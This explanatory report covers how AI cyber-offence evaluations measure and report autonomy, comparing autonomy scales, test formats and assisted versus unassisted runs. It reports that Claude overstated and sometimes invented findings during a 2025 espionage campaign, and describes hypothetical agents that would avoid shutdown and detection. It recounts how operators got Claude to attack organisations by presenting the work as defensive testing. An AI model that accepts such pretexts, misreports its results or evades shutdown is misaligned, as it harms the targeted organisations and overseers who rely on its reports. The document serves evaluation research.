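# Reporting and Aggregating AI Cyber-Offence Evaluations Across Levels of Autonomy

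## What cyber-offence tests measure and where autonomy enters

A cyber-offence evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems or help a person attack them. Most of the models tested are large language models, general-purpose systems that are trained on text and code and can write programs and operate software tools. Their developers run these tests before release, and government bodies and outside firms run others. The results inform decisions about whether a model needs further safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is one of the main public testers. Since 2023, it has moved from questions in a chat window to security puzzles and then to simulated networks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

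The autonomy level of a test run is how much of the deciding and acting the tester leaves to the AI system rather than to a person. In an unassisted run, the system gets a goal and no human help until the run ends. In an assisted run, a person gives hints, makes decisions or does part of the work.

### The test formats, and who acts in each

The simplest format is an exam. The model answers multiple-choice or open questions about security, and software marks the answers. AISI often uses hundreds of questions. Neither the model nor a person interacts with a target, so the autonomy level hardly applies. Exams are easy to repeat across models, but they become less useful over time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, attributes this to contamination, when the questions turn up in a model's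 training data, and saturation, when scores are too high to distinguish between models.

In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the tester sets up a vulnerable server containing a secret string, the flag, and the model scores if it breaks in and returns the string. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that CTFs are appealing because they can be graded by comparing two strings. But a run that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first, so testers add checkpoints or read the logs. Hundreds of people have played public CTFs, so testers already have a human baseline, but solutions have also been published. The model usually takes every action in a CTF itself.

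A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The model has to explore the network, back out of dead ends and use what it finds in one part in another. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the work would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A range yields two results, the average number of steps completed and the share of attempts that reach the final goal (end-to-end completion). In the same ten runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported an average of 22 of 32 steps (69%) and end-to-end completion in 3 of 10 attempts (30%). Here too the model acts alone, and on "The Last Ones" it faces no active defenders.

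In expert red-teaming, security specialists probe a model using their own judgement instead of a fixed list of tasks. The specialist and the model share the work, and how much each does can change from minute to minute. AISI prefers the term "task-based probing" for part of this work. Ghanem describes two ways of doing it. A person can try to solve a puzzle and ask the model questions along the way, or the model can try to solve it while a person gives it hints between steps. Specialists learn roughly how close a model is to succeeding, but they rarely get a success rate that can be compared with another laboratory's.

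In controlled trials, some participants work with the AI and others with resources such as a search engine, and the difference in what they achieve is the uplift. The person acts, using the model as a resource. The defensive study *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) has a design that would carry over to offence. Each participant repairs two pieces of vulnerable code by hand and two with a language model, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Participants have web access in both conditions, so the comparison isolates what the model adds. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) has a weaker design. It gave one novice an AI attack framework and compared the results with those of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition, so the effect of the tool cannot be separated from other differences between the novice and the contestants.

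Trials of this kind are rare. An appendix to the Frontier Model Forum's report lists 44 public documents on offensive cyber evaluation, though the Forum says the list is incomplete. The Forum marks two of them, both from Meta in 2024, as containing an uplift study.

### Inside a run

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. It passes the model's command to a machine, returns the output and prompts the model to continue. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In AISI's probing, according to Ghanem, the standard prompt between steps is an instruction to try the next best step by the agent's own judgement. A person who wants to steer the agent types a different instruction instead. An assisted run and an unassisted one can therefore use the same model, scaffold and target and differ by a single typed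 line. Scaffolds vary between developers, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this lack of standardisation as one reason developers' results are hard to compare.

An attempt is one run from the starting state until the model succeeds, gives up or hits a limit. A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so testers repeat them and report the solve rate, the share that reach the goal. Other reports count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is a much more generous measure. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluation firm Irregular, uses this measure when it reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 small challenges "at least once".

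The token budget caps how much text a model may process in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. AISI has used 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its CTF-style tasks to keep results comparable over time, and up to 100 million on ranges. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million. A failure on a small budget may just mean that the run stopped too early. If success is still rising as the budget grows, the score is a lower bound.

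Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and place filters around them. Testers often switch these safeguards off to see the most a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes further rounds of testing after the safeguards are in place and again close to release. A result with safeguards off indicates what an attacker might get if the safeguards failed, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would get. Such results are closer to what users can get from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

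### Five things that one score runs together

Suppose a test simulates a fictional firm with three machines on an office network. The goal is to read a marked file on the firm's records server, which runs an outdated program with a known flaw. Last year's model, working alone, reads the file in 2 of 10 attempts. A tester could change any one of five things.

| Property | Starting version | Changed version |
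|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model | Last year's model | This year's model |
| Autonomy in the run | No human help | A person suggests which machine to try whenever the model stalls |
| Difficulty of the task | Three machines on one network | A firewall in front of the records server, which adds two steps |
| Information at the start | The goal only | The goal and the source code of the outdated program |
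| Starting access | A network connection, no password | An employee's password |

Suppose a second report gives 7 of 10 for this year's model, starting with the employee's password. The two figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the rise comes from the model, so the tester also has to run this year's model without the password. If that gives 3 of 10, the better model accounts for one of the five extra successes and the password for the other four.

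Capability can't be observed directly, but a solve rate is evidence of it under the other four conditions and a particular scaffold and budget. AISI has cautioned that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model would complete more tasks with better tools or prompts. Even a detailed record of how far a run got leaves some doubt about why it stopped. AISI notes that a model that stalls partway through a range may lack either the security skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

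Autonomy in the run is a setting that the tester chooses, but the word is also used for an ability of the model, which causes confusion. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures AI autonomy by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Autonomy in this sense belongs under capability in the table.

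What happens when a report blends autonomy levels is easy to see in a small older experiment. Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 beginner-level puzzles. It solved 18 unaided and two more after brief hints, and the paper reports an overall success rate of 80%. The unassisted rate is 18 out of 25, or 72%. The 80% is a rate for a model with a person standing by. The model is long out of date and the difference is only eight points, but on harder tasks, where models stall more often, hints could account for much more of the total. (Published scales divide the ground between full human control and none into named levels.)

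Evaluators usually rate a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for people. AISI sorts its tasks into tiers by the experience a human would need. Of the 70 tasks in its open-weight comparison, 18 are for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in security, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Difficulty tiers are independent of autonomy level, because a model can do an expert task with help and a beginner's task without it. Models' success rates also do not always fall as the tiers get harder. On Irregular's suite of tasks on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, Elite.

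Information covers whatever the model receives before it starts. Source code is the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that results from tests where models analyse source code do not reliably carry over to settings where an attacker cannot see it. A written plan of attack in the opening prompt is a less clear case, because a person has already made some of the decisions even though nobody intervenes during the run. The label "unassisted" would be accurate but misleading unless the report also states what the prompt contained.

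Starting access is the foothold the model begins with. Ghanem explains that AISI's early ranges assumed the attacker was already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in and the testers wanted to know what happens next. The most recent major result shows how much starting access can matter. In late 2026 AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective, and that the two newest OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault.

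But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise". No person helped the models, so the error did not change the autonomy level. The runs remain strong evidence that these models can take over a network from within, but they don't show whether the models can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

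### The two risks behind the interest in autonomy

Developers' safety frameworks word their thresholds differently, but the Frontier Model Forum finds that they converge on two dangers. One is that a model helps a person with little skill mount a sophisticated attack. The other is that a system carries out a whole attack on its own.

Help for the unskilled increases the number of people who can attack. Automation increases the number of attacks each of them can launch, because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, full automation would remove the bottleneck of human involvement. The size of that effect follows from simple arithmetic. If an attack takes *h* hours of skilled work by hand, the attacker has *H* hours available and the AI does a share *a* of the work, the number of attacks is

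N = H / (h × (1 − a)).

An attacker who works 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours per attack can carry out two attacks a week without automation. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decision points. At 80% the formula gives ten attacks a week, at 90% twenty, and at 99% two hundred. These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the AI's share of the work takes none of the attacker's time and that attacks succeed as often as before. The last few percentage points of automation add far more attacks than the first 80, so a run with "almost no" human help should not be recorded in the same column as a run with none. At 100%, labour drops out of the calculation and the limits become computing power, money and access to the model. On Zero Energy, the median successful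 run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks on their own. Range results since then have made that judgement out of date for simulated networks, but the position is less certain for real ones. Help Net Security reports comments on the Zero Energy test from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own, but warned against taking the test as proof that the models could evade a capable security team.

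Unassisted runs provide direct evidence about the danger of attacks carried out without a person, but it is harder to infer from them how much a model would help an unskilled attacker. If a model succeeds alone, a novice who can get it without its safeguards has little to do except state a goal. A model that fails alone may still be dangerous in a novice's hands, because the step it fails at may be one that any person could manage. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways tests can understate real risk. Only a trial with human participants measures uplift, the help a model gives a human attacker, and AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy.

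## Scales of autonomy and how to place a run on them

Published scales of autonomy use different criteria to set their levels. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) sorts security tools into six levels by which parts of a security job the machine does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for agents of any kind, based on the role left to the user. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) ranks security systems on four levels by how far they act without human approval.

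| Number | Mayoral-Vilches | Feng and colleagues | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools at all | Not used | Recommends only |
| 1 | Tools run commands, a person makes every decision | User as operator: the user plans, the agent helps on request | Copilot for a human operator |
| 2 | AI helps to plan, a person carries out the actions | User as collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over | Runs parts of a workflow, needs approval at critical points |
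| 3 | AI runs whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios, a person handles edge cases and validation | User as consultant: the agent leads, the user gives feedback | Plans and executes from start to finish with minimal or no human intervention |
| 4 | AI covers the whole job with minimum intervention, under human oversight | User as approver: the user clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | Not used |
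| 5 | AI handles every task in all conditions with no intervention | User as observer: the user can only watch or switch the agent off | Not used |

A "Level 3" system might therefore need a person on hand for validation, consult its user throughout or need nobody at all.

### Which stages the machine covers

Mayoral-Vilches adapts his levels from the car industry's standard for driving automation. He divides security work into planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and applying countermeasures. At Level 2 the AI only plans, and his example is PentestGPT, an early assistant for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). At Level 3 the AI also scans and exploits, as the research system VulnBot does. At Level 4 it also applies countermeasures. He places CAI, a framework his own team develops, at Level 4 and considers Level 5 aspirational.

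An attack doesn't include the last stage, mitigation, so a tester who goes by the stages alone can't place a system that only attacks above Level 3, however little help it gets. Even the unassisted GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would stop at Level 3. The stages also don't separate Level 4 from Level 5, because the AI covers all four stages at both. Those two levels differ in how much human oversight remains and how wide a range of conditions the system can handle.

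Mayoral-Vilches adds two rules about people. If the system needs a human click to continue, it is at Level 3 at most. If a person can veto anything, even in a review afterwards, it isn't at Level 5. He applies these rules to XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of software flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them, so Mayoral-Vilches counts a human in the loop. That is reasonable for a product whose output is a valid report, but it would be too strict for a capability test, because the review came after the system had found the flaw, and an unassisted run excludes help only until the run ends.

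Even on a single scale, the same level number can have two meanings. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to using the same framework, reprints the table of stages but describes the levels by the supervision they need. In its description, a Level 2 system can scan for vulnerabilities independently while a person validates the results and approves actions, but the table assigns scanning to the machine only from Level 3.

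### What role the user has

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In their example, an agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2 the two divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over a task. At Level 3 the agent does the work and asks for direction, but the user can only comment and request changes. At Level 4 the agent contacts the user mostly when it reaches a login screen or needs a format confirmed, and at Level 5 it just delivers the report.

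The levels differ in what the user can do and when the agent has to ask. They do not depend on the model's capability, so a weak model that works through simple tasks unattended has high autonomy. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. In a cyber test, the choice of tools is therefore part of the scaffold, not the autonomy level.

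This scale suits test runs fairly well because a tester can see what the person did. The top level needs some care because Feng and colleagues define it by the agent's design, under which a Level 5 agent has no means of taking input from the user. In most unassisted tests, the agent could take input but the tester gives none, so the run resembles Level 5 even when the product would not.

### Whether actions need approval

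Shahriar and colleagues apply their four levels to 47 offensive systems from the research literature. They place 39 (83%) at Level 3, five at Level 2, three at Level 1 and none at Level 0. Of 35 defensive systems, only five reach Level 3. They attribute the gap partly to acceptable risk, since defenders working on live networks have reasons to keep a person in charge.

The scale puts 83% of offensive systems on its top level, Level 3, so it distinguishes little among them. Level 3 also combines systems with "minimal or no human intervention", two conditions that differ greatly in how many attacks one person can run. "End-to-end" is a loose description as well. Only 13 of the surveyed papers cover post-exploitation, the work that follows a break-in, such as moving to other machines, so at least 26 of the 39 Level 3 systems do not cover that stage.

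Shahriar and colleagues state that their levels describe the authority a system is designed to hold, not the capability of the model inside it. The 83% therefore reflects what researchers chose to build and does not measure how often these systems succeed.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Mayoral-Vilches places VulnBot at Level 3, and so do Shahriar and colleagues, but that is the middle of his scale, where a person handles edge cases, and the top of theirs. They also disagree about how autonomous PentestGPT is. Mayoral-Vilches says a person carries out every action, whereas Shahriar and colleagues cite the tool as an example of the trend towards fully autonomous execution. A conversion table between scales could not settle this disagreement, so someone would have to look at what the person did in a particular run.

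The approval required can also vary within a run. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes five levels for security actions and sets the highest permitted level separately for each class of action and each phase of work. At Level 2, the system prepares an action and executes it only after a person explicitly approves it. At Level 4, it acts, and people learn of the action afterwards or not at all. One system could scan at Level 4 and exploit at Level 2 in the same run.

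*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares other scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures the share of tasks that the AI can do without its principal, the person it works for. A scale from the OECD classifies systems by what a person has to do for an action to go ahead. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless someone stops it, and with a human "out of the loop", it acts alone.

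### Beyond the top of the scales

In policy research, highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) are systems that would operate more independently than any current test range requires. A HACCA would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Its work would match that of at least ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. It would also sustain itself by setting up its own computing infrastructure, coordinating its copies, acquiring money and computing power, avoiding detection and shutdown, and adapting when defences change.

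Treating this as a Level 6 would be a mistake. The definition combines low human involvement with a high level of skill, and a weak system could operate with little human involvement but lack the skill. The definition also covers work that the tester does for the model in an ordinary evaluation. On a cyber range, the tester provides the machines, pays for the computing and chooses the target. An agent's completing the range without help does not show whether it could do any of this itself.

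### One campaign on every scale

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes who did what in each phase. Bengio and colleagues cite this campaign for the 80–90% figure.

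Human operators chose the targets, built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude then mapped the targets' networks without guidance, looked for weaknesses and wrote up its findings. The operators reviewed these and decided whether to go on to exploitation. Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and worked out where they gave access, while the operators reviewed the passwords and authorised entry to especially sensitive systems. Claude sorted the data by intelligence value, and the operators approved what to take out. Claude wrote the documentation with no human involvement.

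In its shorter post of the same title, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. The placements below apply the published definitions to this account.

| Scale | Placement of the campaign | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3 (of 0 to 5) | The AI planned, scanned and exploited, but needed human approval to continue |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 (of 1 to 5) | People mainly signed off consequential actions |
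| Shahriar and colleagues | Level 2 (of 0 to 3) | Critical decisions required approval |
| *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | No single level | Scanning needed no approval, the move to exploitation did |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in Lassiter and Bent | Level 3 (of 1 to 5) | The AI did most tasks but relied on people for critical decisions |
| OECD, in Lassiter and Bent | In the loop at the decision points, on or out of it in between | People approved some steps and left the rest to run |

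The campaign falls well short of a HACCA, since people selected the victims, built the framework and held the decisions to escalate.

Some of these placements are debatable. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, a person who redirects the agent after reading its findings acts as a consultant, so parts of the campaign might belong at Level 3. Shahriar and colleagues' Level 2 describes the approvals almost word for word, though their phrase "minimal" intervention could suggest Level 3. Placement under *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is difficult because one approval covered a whole phase. The operators approved the move to exploitation, and Claude then took many actions without individual approval.

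### Why 80–90% does not fix a level

The scales depend mostly on what the person does, so two runs in which the AI does the same share of the work can be at different levels. Suppose an attack takes 100 equal units of effort and the AI does 90 of them. If the person spends the other ten at the start, choosing the target and writing instructions, and then leaves the agent with no way to ask for help, Feng and colleagues would call the run Level 5. If the person instead spends the ten units approving every action before it happens, the run is Level 1. If the agent gets stuck halfway and the person takes over the keyboard for ten units, it is Level 2.

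The percentage also depends on which tasks are counted in the total. Anthropic's full report gives 80–90% of "tactical work", which excludes strategic tasks such as choosing targets. The shorter post gives 80–90% of "the campaign". Both figures can't be exact unless the strategic tasks took almost no effort, but somebody had to design and build the framework.

Clock time gives yet another answer. In the full report, Anthropic sets Claude's hours beside the operators' minutes for two example sequences. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operators two to ten minutes. Extracting data from a database took two to six hours against five to twenty minutes. Pairing the low ends together and the high ends together gives:

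| Sequence | Low ends | High ends |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 60 / (60 + 2) = 97% | 240 / (240 + 10) = 96% |
| Extracting data | 120 / (120 + 5) = 96% | 360 / (360 + 20) = 95% |

If the ends do not pair up this way, the AI's share could be anywhere from 86% to 99%. The choice affects estimates of how far an attacker can scale up. Under the formula for attacks per week, an attacker who can carry out ten when the AI does 80% of the work can carry out fifty when it does 96%. Neither figure is safe to use for the whole campaign, because the two sequences leave out the preparation and an hour of Claude's time is not equivalent to an hour of skilled human labour.

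Anthropic bases its 80–90% estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gives no counting method. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for anyone to read and approve each action. (The post originally claimed thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) This evidence rules out human approval of every action, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish between 70%, 80% and 90%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. Its records would therefore omit any work the operators did by hand or with other software, and counting that work would lower the AI's share.

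Outside experts disputed the claim soon after it appeared. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* names Dan Tentler among the sceptics, citing the technology site Ars Technica. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* gives the best account of the objection, though second-hand: researchers wondered why malicious hackers should get dramatically better results from AI than other users. CyberScoop found experts divided and pointed to evidence on the other side, including a framework from New York University researchers that automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available model.

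There is now less reason to share the sceptics' doubts about what such models can do, because newer models have taken over simulated networks without help. But those results don't confirm the figure for this campaign, which ran on a 2025 Claude model. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming passwords that did not work. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, people had to come back to check whether passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign. An approval count can miss this work, because an operator who spends an hour testing claims and then clicks once is counted as making a single decision.

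### The facts that place a run

If testers record what happened in a run, readers can place it on whichever autonomy scale they prefer. Four kinds of fact are enough to place most runs.

**The number and kind of interventions.** An approval, a password, a suggestion about what to try next, a correction and a takeover are different kinds of help, and a log should keep them apart. It should also give the time of each one, since advice during a run counts as assistance and a review afterwards need not. Lassiter and Bent reproduce two formulas for frequency, which in words are:

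intervention rate = runs with at least one intervention / all runs

interventions per step = all interventions / all steps

If ten campaigns each run for 1,000 steps and include five human decisions, the intervention rate (the share of campaigns with any human intervention) is 100%, but there are only 50 interventions in 10,000 steps, or 0.5%. The system looks dependent on people by the first measure and almost independent by the second. A report needs both figures. It also needs to define a step, because a scaffold that bundles two commands into one step halves the number of steps and doubles the interventions per step.

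**Who chose the targets and the next steps.** In the espionage campaign, people chose the organisations, and Claude chose which systems to examine inside them. In an evaluation, the tester nearly always sets the target, so runs differ in who decides the next step. The record should also include the opening instructions, in case they contain a plan.

The record should name the stages where the system started and stopped, and any stage in between that a person did. "End-to-end" is too vague, as the survey's 39 systems show.

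Placing a run on a scale involves listing which actions had to wait for a person's approval and whether someone could have stopped the others. It also helps to note how often the person refused, since a person who accepts every request within a second adds little control. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve whatever the agent proposes.

We can apply these facts to the small test of a fictional firm with three office machines, in the version where a person suggests which machine to try whenever the model stalls. Suppose the person makes two such suggestions in one run.

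| Fact | Espionage campaign | Office test with two hints |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, plus checks of the AI's findings | Two suggestions |
| Targets and next steps | People chose the organisations, the AI chose most next steps | The tester set the goal, a person chose two next steps, the model chose the rest |
| Stages covered by the AI | Mapping the network through to data theft and documentation | Planning, scanning and exploiting |
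| Approval | Needed for exploitation, for the use of stolen passwords and for taking data out | Not needed |

The office test is at Level 3 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, it could be at Level 4, because the person stepped in only when the agent was blocked, or at Level 3, because the help they gave was direction. On Shahriar and colleagues' scale, two hints and no approvals count as minimal intervention, so the run is at Level 3, as it would have been with no hints.

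## Testing the same model with and without human help

A log of interventions records how much help a model received during a run, but not whether the model needed it. A model that reached the goal after two hints might have reached it without them. To find out, a tester has to run the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of help.

### Finding the least help that is enough

Feng and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call an assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a target pass rate and looks for the smallest amount of help the agent needs to reach it. An ordinary capability test instead fixes the amount of help, usually at none, and measures the pass rate.

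1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a pass rate, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5, the top of their scale of user roles.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent. At first the user only does what a Level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. In the next round the user also gives Level 3 help, such as feedback and direction, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches T.
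4. The user records every involvement, in an automatic log or a diary.
5. The tester compares the record from the successful round with the descriptions of the levels and assigns the one that fits.

An agent that needs an operator would go through all five rounds, which is expensive. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest starting at the level the tester expects of the agent, then reducing help if it succeeds and adding more if it fails.

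As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester has 20 capture-the-flag tasks, allows one attempt at each task per round, and sets T at 60%, or 12 tasks.

| Round | Help allowed | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Human minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 of 20 | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | Approvals, and files or passwords the agent lacks | 11 of 20 | 55% | 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus advice on what to try next | 15 of 20 | 75% | 6 |

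The agent first passes in round 3, so it is at Level 3. It would be at Level 4 if T were 50%, and at Level 5 if T were 40%. One more success in round 2 would also have raised it to Level 4. The level means little without T and the task set. If a report prints the whole table, readers can apply their own threshold.

The proposal is also in tension with Feng and colleagues' treatment of autonomy as a design decision. The agent's design stays the same between rounds, but the level it gets depends on how well it performs, and an easier set of tasks would raise that level. The procedure measures how little help an agent needs to be reliable on given tasks, which is useful to know but is partly a measure of capability. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it.

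The argument for testing a model both with and without human help is strongest where safety frameworks set thresholds. Many frameworks base these on whether an agent can complete some dangerous task on its own. Feng and colleagues point out that one agent may succeed alone while another succeeds only after its user gives a simple approval, and that the two pose similar risks in practice. A test without help would put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

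### What a little help adds

The first benchmarks to compare agents with and without human help date from 2024. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini et al., 2024) gave an agent 33 penetration-testing tasks. It solved 21% alone and 64% when a person divided the work into steps and handed them over one at a time. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) used 40 tasks from professional competitions and gave agents either the goal alone or a fixed series of intermediate questions. With the questions, GPT-4o solved seven tasks instead of five and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six instead of seven, but differences this small could be due to chance.

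Agents have since become much better at working alone, so a human helper has less to add. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* provides the best recent comparison. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held a 24-hour university contest with 17 challenges written for the event so that no solutions were in circulation. Alongside the human teams, they ran 12 configurations without human help, combining each of four scaffolds with three Claude models. Each configuration had up to three attempts per challenge. The best, a proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

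Tang and colleagues then asked the agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in at critical points. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place.

The point totals also show the difficulty of the challenges solved only with human help. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, and only one combination of tiers fits all the totals.

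| Difficulty tier | Agent alone | After the retries with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Medium | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Hard | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 12 of 17 (71%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

So the person did not get the agent through the remaining hard challenge. The help recovered one easy challenge and one medium challenge.

Tang and colleagues describe one of the two in detail. The challenge was a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when given the right password. The agent's test machine had no display, so the program would not start, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to fix that. A person with experience in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form) intervened three times, and the agent did the rest of the work. The person told the agent to study the code instead of running it, supplied a file that a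 firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code.

The test machine caused two of the three problems. An attacker with an ordinary desktop computer would have had a display and could have downloaded the file, so the model's failure without help partly reflects the set-up. On Feng and colleagues' scale, supplying a blocked file is Level 4 help, and the advice about where to look is Level 3.

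The results don't establish that human help caused both extra solves, because the retry also gave the agent another attempt and nobody retried the five challenges without help. If the agent had a 20% chance of solving each challenge on any new attempt, it would solve one of the five on average in another unaided round. Luck is unlikely to explain the solve described above, given the missing display, but it could explain the other. The helpers had also built the agent, so they knew how it tended to behave better than most users would.

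### Who decides when help is needed

Under the procedure of Feng and colleagues, the standby user assists when the agent requests it. This only works if agents know when they are stuck. A test from outside security suggests that they often don't. *ProSoftArena* (2026) is a benchmark of work in professional software. On a set of tasks in a code editor, it compared unaided runs with two kinds of help. In one, an expert watched and could take over at any time, then hand control back. In the other, the agent could ask the expert to do something for it. The results for multi-step tasks were:

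| Model | Alone | Agent may ask | Expert may take over | Requests per task | Takeovers per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 0.2 | 3.9 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 15 tasks, so the difference between working alone and being allowed to ask for help is one task for each model. The agents rarely asked, and never did on the simpler tasks, even though GPT-5 failed 44% of those alone and both models solved all of them when the expert could take over. Testers would therefore find a very large benefit from help if they stepped in, but little if they waited to be asked.

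The gains from takeover are partly the expert's own work. On multi-step tasks in the code editor, the expert spent an average of 47.5 seconds per task with GPT-5 and 62.4 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL. A person working without AI takes an average of 83 seconds per task across all the multi-step tasks in the benchmark. If the code-editor tasks are typical, the expert spent more than half the time needed to do them without AI.

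The table also shows that GPT-5 led Qwen2.5-VL by 20 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by less than seven with takeovers. A skilled helper can make up for much of what the weaker model lacks. If the same holds in security, a low unassisted score is poor evidence that a model would be of little use to a skilled attacker.

### People can hold a model back

Human help does not always make a model more successful. Feng and colleagues note that people may introduce errors if the material is too complex for them to follow. In the contest run by Tang and colleagues, 41 of the 95 contestants took part in the study and could use a chat assistant with the same three Claude models as the agents. The best unaided agent still outscored all but one of the human teams, with only about four hours of running time.

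Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 participants. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

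This makes it hard to assign an autonomy level. The person carried out every action, which points to a low level, but the model made most of the decisions. A tester who logs only who ran each command, and not who chose it, would miss the model's role.

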